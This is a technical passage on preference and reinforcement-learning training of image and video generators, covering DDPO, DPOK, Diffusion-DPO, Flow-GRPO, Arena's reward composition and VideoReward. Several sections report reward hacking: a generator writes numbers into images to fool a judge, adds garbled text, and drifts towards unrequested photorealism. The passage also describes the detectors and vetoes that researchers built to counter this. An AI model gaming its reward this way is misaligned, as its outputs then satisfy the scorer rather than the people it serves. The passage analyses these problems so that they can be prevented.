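A language model gives the probability of an answer directly, as the product of its tokens' probabilities. A diffusion model offers no such shortcut, because many different sequences of noisy images can end in the same picture. The probability of the picture is the total over all of them:

$$p_\theta(x_0\mid c) = \int p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\; dx_{1:T}$$

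Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a realistic model, but each factor inside it is a bell curve whose value is easy to calculate.

Two groups used this fact independently in May 2023: Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, and Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*. They treated each denoising step as an action. The situation is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is the choice of the next image. The reward is zero until the last step, when the reward model scores the finished picture. The direction in which to change the model is then

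$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big]$$

which contains only the probabilities of single steps. Suppose the prompt is "four wolves in the park" and one attempt shows four wolves while another shows three. Training makes every step that led to the first picture more likely relative to the steps that led to the second. The formula gives all the steps in an attempt the same credit, even if only a few of them settled the number of wolves.

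The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) distinguishes this approach from two other main families of training methods, those that pass gradients back through the reward model and those that learn directly from preference pairs.

### Policy gradients: DDPO and DPOK

Black and colleagues named their method denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO) and applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4. DDPO uses PPO's clipping with a limit of 0.0001, far tighter than the 0.2 that worked best on simulated robots. It also compares each reward with a running average for the same prompt, much as GRPO later compared rewards within groups.

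One of their rewards was the aesthetics predictor, which was trained on 176,000 human ratings. Training with this reward turned a model that made natural-looking images of animals into one that made artistic drawings, probably because the highest-rated images in the predictor's data were mostly artworks.

Black and colleagues also used AI feedback as a reward. LLaVA, an open image-reading assistant, described each picture, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. The original model had never successfully drawn "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would have had no success to reinforce. The model improved because it was trained on many combinations of animals and activities at once, and progress on the easier ones carried over. Nearly all the images also became more like cartoons, which was not a goal of the training. The researchers suggested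 that the original training data mostly showed such scenes as cartoons, or that cartoons were easier for LLaVA to recognise.

LLaVA was also easy to exploit. When the task was to draw a given number of animals, the generator learned to write the number in the picture. One image had "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. Black and colleagues used no KL penalty and picked the last version of the model before its images visibly deteriorated. They reported no human evaluation, so the evidence for DDPO is reward scores and sample images.

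Fan and colleagues did add a KL penalty, but calculating it for finished images needs the same intractable probabilities. They proved that the divergence between finished images is never larger than the sum of the divergences at each step:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}}(x_0\mid c)\big) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\big)\Big]$$

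Here $p_{\text{pre}}$ is the original model. If both models use the same amount of randomness at a step, that step's term is the squared distance between their predictions divided by $2\sigma_t^2$, which takes little computation. Penalising the sum is stricter than necessary, since it would also penalise a model that produced the same pictures as the original through different intermediate steps.

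DPOK (2023) used reinforcement learning to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward scores, with a separate model for each of four prompts. It compared the results with supervised fine-tuning on 20,000 of the original model's images, weighted by reward. Eight raters judged sets of images side by side and, on average, preferred the reinforcement learning models for both image quality and match with the prompt. The raters did not compare either method with the original model.

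Training could correct a model's misreading of a prompt. Given "Four roses", the original model tended to draw whiskey, because Four Roses is also a whiskey brand. After training on that prompt, it drew flowers, and its average ImageReward score rose from −0.52 to 1.12. Training on many prompts at once also worked, but took longer and needed more tuning. With 183 prompts, the average score rose from 0.13 to 0.58, while the aesthetics score barely changed.

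Fan and colleagues tested the KL penalty by training models with and without it on the prompt "A green colored rabbit". Without the penalty, some images had over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. The model trained with it scored high on both ImageReward and aesthetics. In supervised fine-tuning, the penalty also made the images look better but generally lowered their ImageReward scores.

The KL penalty may not be essential. On the same four prompts, DDPO without one reached higher ImageReward scores than Fan and colleagues had reported, although its aesthetics score on the four-wolves prompt began to fall within 25,000 reward queries, a sign of over-optimisation. Black and colleagues cited Gao's finding that a KL penalty may do no more than stopping training early. A test on a single prompt, for a green rabbit, is too narrow to settle whether the penalty is needed.

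### Gradients through the reward model

DDPO and DPOK need only the reward's value, so they work even with a reward like file size, which Black and colleagues also tried. A learned reward model is a neural network, so one can also calculate how each small change to an image would change its score. Reward feedback learning (ReFL), which Xu and colleagues introduced along with ImageReward, passes this information back into the generator, so training uses the direction of improvement as well as the score of each attempt.

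Doing this through all the denoising steps takes a lot of memory and can be numerically unstable. Xu and colleagues found that they could avoid most of it, because a diffusion model can roughly predict the finished picture from any step. In a 40-step process, ImageReward gave these predictions uniformly low scores up to step 15. Good pictures began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, and after that the scores generally separated good from bad.

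ReFL therefore runs the process normally up to a random step among the last ten, predicts the final picture directly from there, scores it, and adjusts the model through that one step. Always using the last step made training very unstable and gave bad results. The method also overfitted quickly, so the researchers gave the reward a small weight and mixed in ordinary diffusion training on captioned images, much as OpenAI had mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's training.

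People ranked images from several versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, all trained with the same reward model. The table shows how often each version beat the original on prompts from real users.

| Training method | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|
| ReFL | 58.8% |
| Fine-tuning on images sorted by reward | 55.2% |
| Fine-tuning weighted by reward | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own best images, one round | 49.9% |
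| The same, three rounds | 21.0% |

Training a generator repeatedly on its own highest-scoring images can quickly make it worse, as the fall from 49.9% to 21.0% shows. ReFL has a modest advantage. People preferred images that ImageReward had selected from large batches over randomly selected ones 77.1% of the time. The two tests differ, but they suggest that choosing among many images could improve results more than training with ReFL. The study didn't include DDPO or DPOK, which appeared a month later.

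Other researchers found ways to pass gradients through more of the process. Ma and colleagues describe DRaFT, which passes gradients back through either the whole chain of steps, using memory-saving techniques, or only the last few. They regard such methods as less noisy than policy gradients when the reward model allows them.

### Preference pairs without a reward model

Wallace and colleagues extended DPO to diffusion models in a method called Diffusion-DPO, outlined in the textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025). The method's training data came from Pick-a-Pic, according to *ColorFLUX* (2026).

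The ordinary DPO loss needs the probability of each finished output. Diffusion-DPO uses the probability of the whole denoising path instead, as *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2024) sets out:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{0:T}\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{0:T}\mid c)} \;-\; \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{0:T}\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{0:T}\mid c)}\right)\right]$$

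- $c$ is the prompt, $x^w_0$ is the image the voter preferred, and $x^l_0$ is the rejected one.
- $x_{0:T}$ is an image together with all the noisy versions on the path that leads to it.
- $p_\theta$ is the model in training and $p_{\text{ref}}$ its frozen starting copy, while $\beta$ and $\sigma$ work as in ordinary DPO.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the pairs in the dataset and over the paths that could have produced each image.

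The dataset contains finished images but no paths, and sampling a full path for every image would be slow. Diffusion-DPO therefore adds fresh noise to each image, as in ordinary diffusion training, and minimises an upper bound on the loss that needs only one random step at a time. *Preference Alignment on Diffusion Model* (2025) describes this as building the evidence lower bound, the usual computable stand-in for a diffusion model's likelihood, into the DPO objective. Since every step is a bell curve, the logarithms reduce to squared errors:

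$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-w_t\big[(e^w_\theta - e^w_{\text{ref}}) - (e^l_\theta - e^l_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big)\Big], \qquad e = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2$$

Each $e$ is a model's error in predicting the noise added to an image. The superscript shows whether the image was preferred or rejected, and the subscript shows whether the model is the trained or frozen one. The weight $w_t$ combines $\beta$, the number of steps and the noise level. The loss falls when the trained model's denoising improves more on preferred images than on rejected ones, relative to the frozen model.

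Suppose the frozen model has an error of 0.50 on both images. If the trained model's errors are 0.48 on the preferred image and 0.53 on the rejected one, the bracket equals −0.05. With a weight of 20, the predicted chance that the preferred image wins is $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. Errors of 0.52 and 0.57 also give 73%, although the trained model is then worse than the frozen one at denoising both images. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in error, so it can improve without the pictures improving.

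Like ordinary DPO, Diffusion-DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, and the images in Pick-a-Pic came from generators other than the one being trained. *Preference Alignment on Diffusion Model* describes several variants. Online versions build new pairs during training, usually ranked by a model. Diffusion-KTO needs only a like or dislike for each image, and another variant gives more weight to the early denoising steps.

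### Stable Diffusion 3

DDPO, DPOK and ReFL were research demonstrations on already public versions of Stable Diffusion. The clearest documented use of human-feedback training in a major image generator of the period is Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) states that the researchers aligned the model with DPO after training it at full resolution. It is the only image generator that Ma and colleagues name in their list of large models that adopted RLHF or DPO.

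DPO had mixed effects on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether an image matches the objects, numbers, colours and positions in the prompt. For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, DPO raised the overall score from 0.68 to 0.71. Counting improved from 0.66 to 0.73 and colours from 0.74 to 0.83, but the score for placing objects correctly fell from 0.40 to 0.34. This score may have fallen because people voted for the images they liked without checking where the objects were.

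Most of the model's ability to follow prompts came from earlier training. Before DPO, it already scored 0.68 on GenEval, slightly above the 0.67 of OpenAI's DALL·E 3. In a smaller test model, replacing half the training captions with more detailed, AI-written ones raised the overall score by 6.5 percentage points, about twice the larger model's gain from DPO. However, GenEval does not measure how good a picture looks, which is a large part of what people vote on.

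*Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2024) describes a fast generator that can make an image in a single step. The researchers trained a small set of additional weights with Diffusion-DPO, used the resulting model to teach the fast one, and then added the same weights to the fast model. People preferred its images to those of a version without DPO 56% of the time, a modest gain. The additional weights brought out more detail and removed duplicated objects.

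The Stable Diffusion 3 paper appeared in March 2024, about three months before Stability AI released the first downloadable weights. It describes how the researchers trained the models they tested, so its account may not apply to every version that reached users.

Human ratings also influenced image generators less directly, through data filtering. Stability AI's researchers removed images with low predicted aesthetics scores from Stable Diffusion 3's training data, and earlier versions of Stable Diffusion had used the aesthetics predictor for the same purpose. This filtering changes which images the base model learns from, but nobody compares the model's own outputs. A developer that mentions only aesthetics scores has therefore not shown that it used human-feedback training.

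## Reinforcement learning in production image models, 2025–2026

In 2024 Stable Diffusion 3 stood out among major image generators because its developer documented preference training. By 2026 such training was routine. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists DPO, GRPO and learned reward models among the things that successful image generation now depends on. Alibaba's reports on two models that anyone can download, *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) and *Z-Image* (2025), describe both DPO and GRPO. Microsoft's *Lens* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with an AI judge, and *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) is devoted to the reinforcement learning of a later Qwen model.

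GRPO did not work on these models at first, because most new image generators had stopped using randomness during denoising.

### Putting the randomness back

Stable Diffusion 3 and most of its successors use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Training mixes a picture $x_0$ with noise $x_1$ to get $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$, where $t$ is the share of noise. A network learns the velocity $v = x_1 - x_0$, the direction from picture to noise. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise at $t=1$ and follows the velocity backwards to $t=0$, along a path determined entirely by the starting noise.

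DDPO and DPOK trained a model by adjusting the probabilities of its random denoising steps. Deterministic steps have no convenient probability to adjust, and a model that always takes the same path from the same noise explores very little.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by replacing each deterministic step of size $h$ with a random one:

$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat{x}_1\Big] + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\;\epsilon, \qquad \hat{x}_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta$$

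Here $v_\theta$ is the network's velocity, $\hat{x}_1$ is its estimate of the noise in the current image, $\epsilon$ is fresh noise, and $\sigma_t$ sets how much fresh noise to add. The random step removes more of the old noise than an ordinary step does, then adds new noise. Halfway through a ten-step run, an ordinary step lowers the noise level from 0.5 to 0.4. With the settings that worked best, the random step lowers the old noise to about 0.35 and adds about 0.22 of new noise. The squares of independent noise levels add, so the total is about 0.41, close to the intended 0.4. With very small steps, the match is exact, and the random process produces the same range of images as the deterministic one.

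Each step is again a random draw from a bell curve, so GRPO can adjust the step's probability, and the KL penalty is as simple to compute as it was in DPOK.

Too little noise slowed learning, and too much spoiled the images so badly that every reward was zero and training failed. Training could also use rougher images. Cutting denoising steps from 40 to 10 during training made it more than four times faster without lowering the final reward, and the finished model still used all 40 steps. DanceGRPO applied a similar approach to video.

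### Objects, spelling and votes

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three separate rewards. The first came from GenEval's grading programs, which rely on an object detector. If a prompt asks for four giraffes and the picture shows three, the counting reward is 0.75. The second measured spelling with a formula from the report on ByteDance's Seedream 2.0 image model. The formula divides the number of character edits needed to correct the text by the text's length, then subtracts the result from one. A sign that reads "OPNE" instead of "OPEN" needs two edits and earns 0.5. The third reward was PickScore, the reward model from Pick-a-Pic.

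The table compares training with and without a KL penalty. The last three columns are automatic scores on a separate set of varied prompts, and higher is better. DeQA rates technical image quality.

| Reward | KL penalty | Score on the trained task | DeQA | Aesthetics | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| GenEval checks | No | 0.63 → 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
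| GenEval checks | Yes | 0.63 → 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| Spelling | No | 0.59 → 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| Spelling | Yes | 0.59 → 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 21.72 → 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 21.72 → 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 |

An object detector does not measure blur or ugly colours, so without a penalty the model's images lost both quality and appeal as it raised its detector score. With the penalty, the model reached almost the same task scores and kept its image quality, though training took longer. This is better evidence for the penalty than DPOK's test on a single prompt for a green rabbit. It also differs from Gao and colleagues' finding that in language models the penalty did no more than stopping early. The two results need not conflict, because Gao and colleagues measured a single learned reward, while these experiments measured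 qualities that the reward did not cover.

The GenEval result is less impressive than it looks because the same programs graded the model in training and testing, although on different prompts. Other tests suggest that the model did learn something general. It trained with two to four objects, and its accuracy with five or six rose from 13% to 48%. On a separate benchmark with different objects and relationships, its score for placing objects in two dimensions rose from 0.29 to 0.54, while its score for texture fell slightly. Training with automated checks raised position accuracy on GenEval from 0.24 to 0.99, whereas DPO training on votes had lowered it in Stable Diffusion 3.

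### Training on finished pictures

Flow-GRPO has to store every denoising step for every image it generates, and it restricts the choice of sampler. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by leaving the denoising steps out of the training objective. It generates images with any sampler, stores only the finished images, and scores them. It then adds noise to these images and trains the network much as in ordinary flow matching, except that it steers the network towards high-scoring images and away from low-scoring ones.

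Each picture first gets a weight $r$ between 0 and 1, which is 0.5 for a picture with the average reward for its prompt. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[r\,\lVert v^{+} - v\rVert^2 + (1-r)\,\lVert v^{-} - v\rVert^2\Big]$$

$$v^{+} = (1-\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} + \beta\,v_\theta, \qquad v^{-} = (1+\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} - \beta\,v_\theta$$

where $v$ is the correct velocity for the noised picture, $v_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction of the model that made it, and $v_\theta$ is the prediction of the model in training. In this formula $\beta$ controls the size of the change and has nothing to do with a KL penalty.

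With $\beta = 1$, $v^{+}$ is the new prediction and $v^{-}$ is its reflection around the old one. For example, if the velocity is a single number and the old model predicts 1.0, a good picture with a correct velocity of 1.2 pulls the new prediction up to 1.2. A bad picture with a correct velocity of 0.8 pulls the reflection down to 0.8, which also moves the new prediction to 1.2. A picture with a weight of 0.5 pulls equally in both directions and leaves the prediction unchanged. Training needs the bad pictures because the model collapsed when trained only on good ones.

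In direct comparisons on four tasks, Zheng and colleagues found their method 3 to 25 times more efficient than Flow-GRPO. It raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 steps, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The starting score was low because the researchers had switched off classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that runs the model with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. The trained model reached 0.98 without guidance, well above the 0.63 that the original model scores with it.

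In *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li (2026) count more than 200 papers in this line of work since mid-2025. Many address a problem with Flow-GRPO, which, like DDPO, gives every denoising step equal credit even though early steps settle the layout and late ones only the details. DenseGRPO, for example, predicts the finished picture from each intermediate step and credits the step with the change in reward. To shorten training, MixGRPO adds randomness only within a short window of steps that moves during training. Its fastest version cut training time by 71%.

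### What Alibaba and Microsoft disclosed

Alibaba first applied supervised fine-tuning to Qwen-Image, a model with 20 billion parameters. According to *Qwen-Image Technical Report*, the training images, which human annotators had helped to select, had to be clear, bright, detailed and photorealistic. Alibaba then used DPO for most of the preference training because it runs efficiently at scale, and used GRPO, with a reward model scoring each attempt, for small refinements.

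Another Alibaba team built Z-Image, which has 6 billion parameters, and gave more detail about who judged what. Its reward model scores how well a picture follows the prompt, how attractive it is, and how AI-generated it looks. To measure how well a picture followed its prompt, the team split the prompt into parts, such as subjects, attributes, actions, layout and style. Human raters clicked on the parts that the picture had got wrong, such as "three cats", which identifies errors more precisely than a vote for a different picture. The share of correct parts became the target score.

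DPO came first and covered only things with a right answer, mainly spelling and the number of objects. A vision-language model sorted images into correct and incorrect ones, and people checked the resulting pairs. The team left matters of taste to GRPO because good pairs for them are slow to collect and need expert annotators. DPO training started with single words and a few objects and moved on to complicated layouts. GRPO then combined the reward model's separate scores to improve realism, attractiveness and prompt-following. *Z-Image* reports that this worked much better than optimising a single reward.

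The report illustrates the benefit of RLHF with pairs of images from before and after that stage, which are weak evidence of how large the benefit is. The finished fast version, Z-Image-Turbo, ranked eighth on the public leaderboard of the testing company Artificial Analysis and first among open models, but that result also reflects the data, the architecture and every other stage. All post-training, including supervised fine-tuning, took 24,000 of the project's 314,000 GPU-hours, or just under 8%, compared with less than 2% for InstructGPT.

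The reward Microsoft described for Lens, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, used no human votes. GPT-4.1 wrote 8,406 prompts and ten criteria for each, and the researchers added a general criterion that the picture be coherent and physically plausible. GPT-4.1-mini scored the pictures against these criteria, and the researchers used DiffusionNFT to train the model on the scores for 180 steps. By the definitions used here, this is AI feedback with a rubric reward, not RLHF.

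*Lens* also tested the effect of prompt selection. Training on a quarter of the prompts instead of all of them lowered the GenEval score from 0.930 to 0.916. Leaving out the prompts that ask for written text had a larger effect, lowering accuracy on a test of complex lettering from 0.869 to 0.832. A model apparently improves most on the kinds of prompts it is trained on, even when the judge can score other kinds too.

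### When the reward rises and the pictures get worse

The most detailed public account of reward hacking in current image models comes from Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena and a site where people compare pictures from two unnamed models. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million pairs of images, from more than 100 generators, that visitors had judged between April 2025 and June 2026. The reward model is a 27-billion-parameter language model that takes images as input and outputs a Bradley–Terry score.

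The researchers used it to train FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter open model from Black Forest Labs. The reward kept climbing, but quality soon levelled off and then fell. At its best, the trained model beat the original in 50.7% of comparisons judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is no better than chance. PickScore gave a similar result, at 46.1%. The pictures from the Arena run stayed at least as attractive as the original's, but they left out more and more of what the prompt specified. A single score for overall appeal allows this because an attractive picture with a missing object can still score well.

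To counter this, Ban and colleagues added two checklists. For the first, they used Gemini to turn 10,000 prompts into 182,230 yes-or-no questions about requested content, an average of 18 per prompt. A question about an object's colour counts as failed if the object is missing. The second checklist covers things that should not be in the image. It applies only to prompts that leave little room for invention, such as one for a logo with no background. It does not apply to a request for a country road in an Impressionist style, where the model can reasonably add a woman or some flowers.

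Each reward caused different problems. Training on the content checklist alone washed out detail, and the resulting model beat the original only 36.6% of the time. Combining the checklist with the preference score led the model to make requested things too obvious. Given a prompt for toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, it added a solid wooden horse on the table. Applying the second checklist to every prompt removed clutter but also turned a harmless background into a flat white field.

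With all three rewards in place, the model beat the original 64.2% of the time. The researchers then examined 205 of its failures and found two recurring exploits. The model added unrequested garbled writing, for example on a napkin, and it drifted towards cinematic photorealism even when the prompt named another style, such as children's illustrator Elsa Beskow's.

They built a detector for each. An AI judge can spot garbled writing in a single picture, but excessive realism is easier to recognise by comparison, so for that the judge also sees the original model's picture for the same prompt. The detectors act as a veto on the preference reward:

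$$\bar z = z - d\,\max(z, 0)$$

Here $z$ is the preference score, rescaled so that the average is 0, and $d$ is 1 if a relevant detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. Suppose a prompt asks for a storybook illustration. Without the veto, a photorealistic picture with a preference score of 1.5 would beat a proper illustration with a score of 0.4. The veto cuts the photorealistic picture's score to 0, so the illustration wins. The veto leaves negative scores unchanged, so a flagged picture at −0.5 stays there.

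The veto gives no reward for avoiding the exploit, whereas a bonus gives the model another score to optimize. When the researchers rewarded pictures for passing the detectors, the win rate was only 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for the veto.

The table shows how often each version beat the original FLUX.2-dev, according to two AI judges. "Arena" and "PickScore" are the reward models that supplied the preference score.

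| Rewards used in training | Arena, Gemini judge | Arena, GPT-5.4 judge | PickScore, Gemini judge | PickScore, GPT-5.4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| Preference and requested content | 58.9% | 55.7% | 57.7% | 53.7% |
| The same, with the second checklist | 64.2% | 56.1% | 58.1% | 61.1% |
| The same, with the veto | 63.5% | 56.7% | 57.1% | 58.5% |
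| Average of the last two models' weights | 66.0% | 57.2% | 62.6% | 62.3% |

With the veto, the model won more often for clean lettering and faithfulness to the prompt and less often for composition and style, and its overall win rate did not rise. The models with and without the veto mostly failed on different prompts, so the researchers averaged the changes that training had made to their weights. The combined model did better than either.

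The evidence for an advantage from 5 million votes is mixed. Gemini preferred the final model trained with Arena's reward model, but GPT-5.4 preferred the one trained with PickScore, which was trained on about a tenth as many choices. In a separate test, reward models trained on 10,000, 100,000 and 500,000 of Arena's pairs and on the full set led to win rates of 53.7%, 60.7%, 61.1% and 64.2%, so the first 100,000 pairs brought most of the gain. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the researchers chose the best of five checkpoints using the same prompts on which they reported results. Gemini also wrote the checklists, which may help explain why its judgments were usually more favorable than GPT-5.4's.

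The better test was a blind vote on Arena's site, where visitors compared the models' pictures with those of other generators. The original FLUX.2-dev had an Elo score of 1133 (±14) and the final version 1202 (±13), a gap that means people would choose the new version over the old about 60% of the time. The model trained without the veto had already reached 1190, so the averaging step may have added little. The final version scored above Tencent's much larger HunyuanImage 3.0 (1151) but well below ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro (1258). The reward model had learned from votes on the same site, so the result mainly shows the image model's success with Arena's own visitors. The experiment was also Arena's work on another company's model and doesn't reveal how Black Forest Labs trained FLUX.2.

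The method transferred only partly to Ideogram 4, another open model. Preference-only training seriously damaged the model, giving it a win rate of 26.6%. Post-training also hurt its lettering, so the researchers had to add a spelling reward. With that reward and the two checklists, the model rose from 1204 to 1224 on the site, a small gain given margins of 4 and 13 points.

High scores on standard benchmarks were a poor predictor of these results. Zheng and colleagues improved Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on every benchmark they tried by training it with the mixture of rewards published with DiffusionNFT, which includes PickScore, GenEval and spelling. A crude reward can do more harm to a stronger starting model, and when Ban and colleagues applied the same recipe to FLUX.2-dev, the result beat the original in only 29% of comparisons.

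Other researchers have looked for the causes of reward hacking in the algorithm itself. GRPO's clipping assumes that the ratio between new and old probabilities stays centred on 1. Liu, He and Li explain that in Flow-GRPO the average ratio drifts below 1, so clipping no longer restrains increases and decreases in probability equally. GRPO-Guard corrects this by recentring the ratios. Another method, GARDO, applies extra penalties only where the reward model is uncertain, because a model in training tends to find inflated scores there. Both methods make a faulty reward harder to exploit, but neither corrects a reward model that gives too little weight to a missing object.

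### The "AI look"

Many generated pictures have a recognisable polished look, with smooth skin, rich colours and dramatic light. Developers may have trained this look into the models, since aesthetics scores and quick votes favour pictures that please at first glance.

The experiments with Flow-GRPO give this some support. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without a KL penalty, the pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. The same model with a penalty kept its variety, so the preference reward clearly can impose a house style if nothing holds it back. The automatic scores gave no warning. Aesthetics rose from 5.39 to 6.15 and the other measures improved too, probably because they reward much the same things as PickScore. (Methods such as DiverseGRPO try to preserve variety by rewarding rarer kinds of picture.)

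Different rewards lead to different looks. The aesthetics predictor in the DDPO experiments turned photographs of animals into artistic drawings, while Arena's reward model pushed illustrations towards cinematic photographs and added generic decoration. Preference training in general therefore doesn't explain a single "AI look", if there is one, but a particular reward trained on a particular public's votes might.

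Earlier training stages could also produce a house style. Alibaba's instruction to pick bright, detailed, photorealistic images for Qwen-Image favoured that look before any preference training began. The Z-Image team describes its supervised fine-tuning as a deliberate narrowing towards consistent aesthetics. Microsoft removed images with low predicted aesthetics scores from the training data for Lens. Generated images in the training data could also contribute to a house style, and the Z-Image team trained a classifier to remove them, partly to protect physical realism.

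These experiments make it likely that preference rewards can strengthen a uniform look, but they don't show how much of the familiar look comes from votes and how much from the earlier selection of images. None of them varied the aesthetics filter alone or measured whether people thought a picture looked machine-made.

Z-Image's reward model addresses the problem by also penalizing pictures that look AI-made. *Z-Image* shows more realistic photographs after this training. The risk is that rewarding realism pushes the model in the same direction as the exploit that Arena had to veto. The Z-Image team had already found that photorealism conflicted with flexibility of style during supervised fine-tuning, and dealt with this by averaging the weights of several differently trained models.

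## Video, sound, 3D objects and robots, 2024–2026

From 2024, developers increasingly applied human-feedback training to video, sound and 3D objects. They kept most of the algorithms used for text and images, but the outputs were harder to judge. A rater has to watch a clip or hear a song before choosing, and the choice may depend on a fault that lasts half a second. Video is the best-documented case.

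### The cost of a video sample

GRPO takes a lot of compute for video because it needs a group of clips for each prompt, and a five-second clip at 24 frames a second has 120 frames. According to *TeleBoost* (2026), a report on post-training a video generator, each clip takes dozens to hundreds of denoising steps, after which the model must decode the frames, often at high resolution. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used 8 GPUs to train Stable Diffusion but 64 to train a text-to-video model, even though it limited the training clips to 480 by 480 pixels.

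Human judgments also take longer. Watching every clip once in a dataset of 182,000 pairs of five-second clips, the size of one described below, would take about 500 hours. Reward models save computation by skipping frames. The one trained on that dataset samples two frames per second, or one in twelve from a 24-frame-per-second clip, so it can miss a brief flicker.

A single score is also a crude signal for a video. If a hand deforms for a moment in an otherwise good clip, a reward of 0.7 doesn't show where or when that happened. *TeleBoost* describes a method that spreads the reward over regions and moments of the clip, so that training can focus on the fault.

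### Separate judgments of picture, motion and text

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected the 182,000 pairs for *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*. Several of the researchers worked on Kling, the video generator of the Chinese company Kuaishou. They used 12 generators to turn 16,000 prompts into 108,000 clips, then paired clips from different generators. Professional annotators compared the clips in each pair on visual quality, motion quality and match with the prompt, and could declare a tie on each.

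The researchers used these judgments to train VideoReward, a reward model built on a 2-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model often gave very different scores to clips that people had called equal, so they used a version that allows for ties:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \theta\, e^{r_B}}$$

The chance that B wins follows the same formula with the scores swapped, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. With $\theta = 1$ there are no ties and the formula is the ordinary one. The researchers set $\theta$ to 5, so two clips with equal scores tie 67% of the time. If A scores 1 point higher, it wins 35% of the time, loses 7% and ties 58%.

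VideoReward computes its visual and motion scores before it processes the prompt, so that a clip's visual score doesn't change with the prompt.

VideoReward predicted 73.6% of people's choices between clips from recent generators, excluding ties. VideoScore, an earlier reward model, predicted 50.2%, no better than chance, although it reached 71.7% on two-second clips from older generators. A video reward model can apparently go out of date within a year or two, as the faults it was trained to detect disappear and new ones appear.

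Liu and colleagues trained a generator with Flow-DPO, their adaptation of Diffusion-DPO to flow matching. A direct adaptation multiplies $\beta$, which sets the strength of the KL penalty, by $(1-t)^2$, where $t$ is the share of noise. At 90% noise, the penalty has only 1% of its full strength, so the model can change most in the early steps, which determine much of the clip's content. They compared this version with one that kept $\beta$ constant. The table shows how often VideoReward scored the trained model's clip above the original model's.

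| Training | Visual quality | Motion quality | Match with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on preferred clips | 61.3% | 76.1% | 46.4% |
| Flow-DPO, penalty fading with noise | 88.4% | 91.2% | 28.1% |
| Flow-DPO, constant penalty | 91.0% | 81.0% | 68.3% |

With the fading penalty, the reward model scored clips higher on appearance and motion but lower on following the prompt, and the clips had visible artifacts. Averaging the three scores could have hidden the drop in prompt-following.

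VideoReward had also relabelled the training pairs, so the table partly measures how well the generator learned to score highly on the model that graded it. Human evaluators also preferred the constant-penalty model to the original, but its total score on VBench, a standard set of automatic tests, rose only from 83.2 to 83.4. Longer training badly damaged the clips, so the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. The generator was an internal research model, and the study does not document how Kuaishou trained Kling.

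The same conflict appeared when the reward was used only to steer denoising, without changing the generator's weights. Steering for visual and motion quality produced clips that beat the original 93% of the time on motion but only 27% of the time on matching the prompt. Steering for the prompt alone produced clips that beat the original 70% of the time on matching the prompt and 46% of the time on motion.

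### DanceGRPO

DanceGRPO brought GRPO to video in May 2025. Like Flow-GRPO, it adds randomness to each denoising step. All clips in a group start from the same noise, because Xue and colleagues found that different starting noise led to reward hacking and unstable training. To save computation, each update skips a random 40% of the denoising steps.

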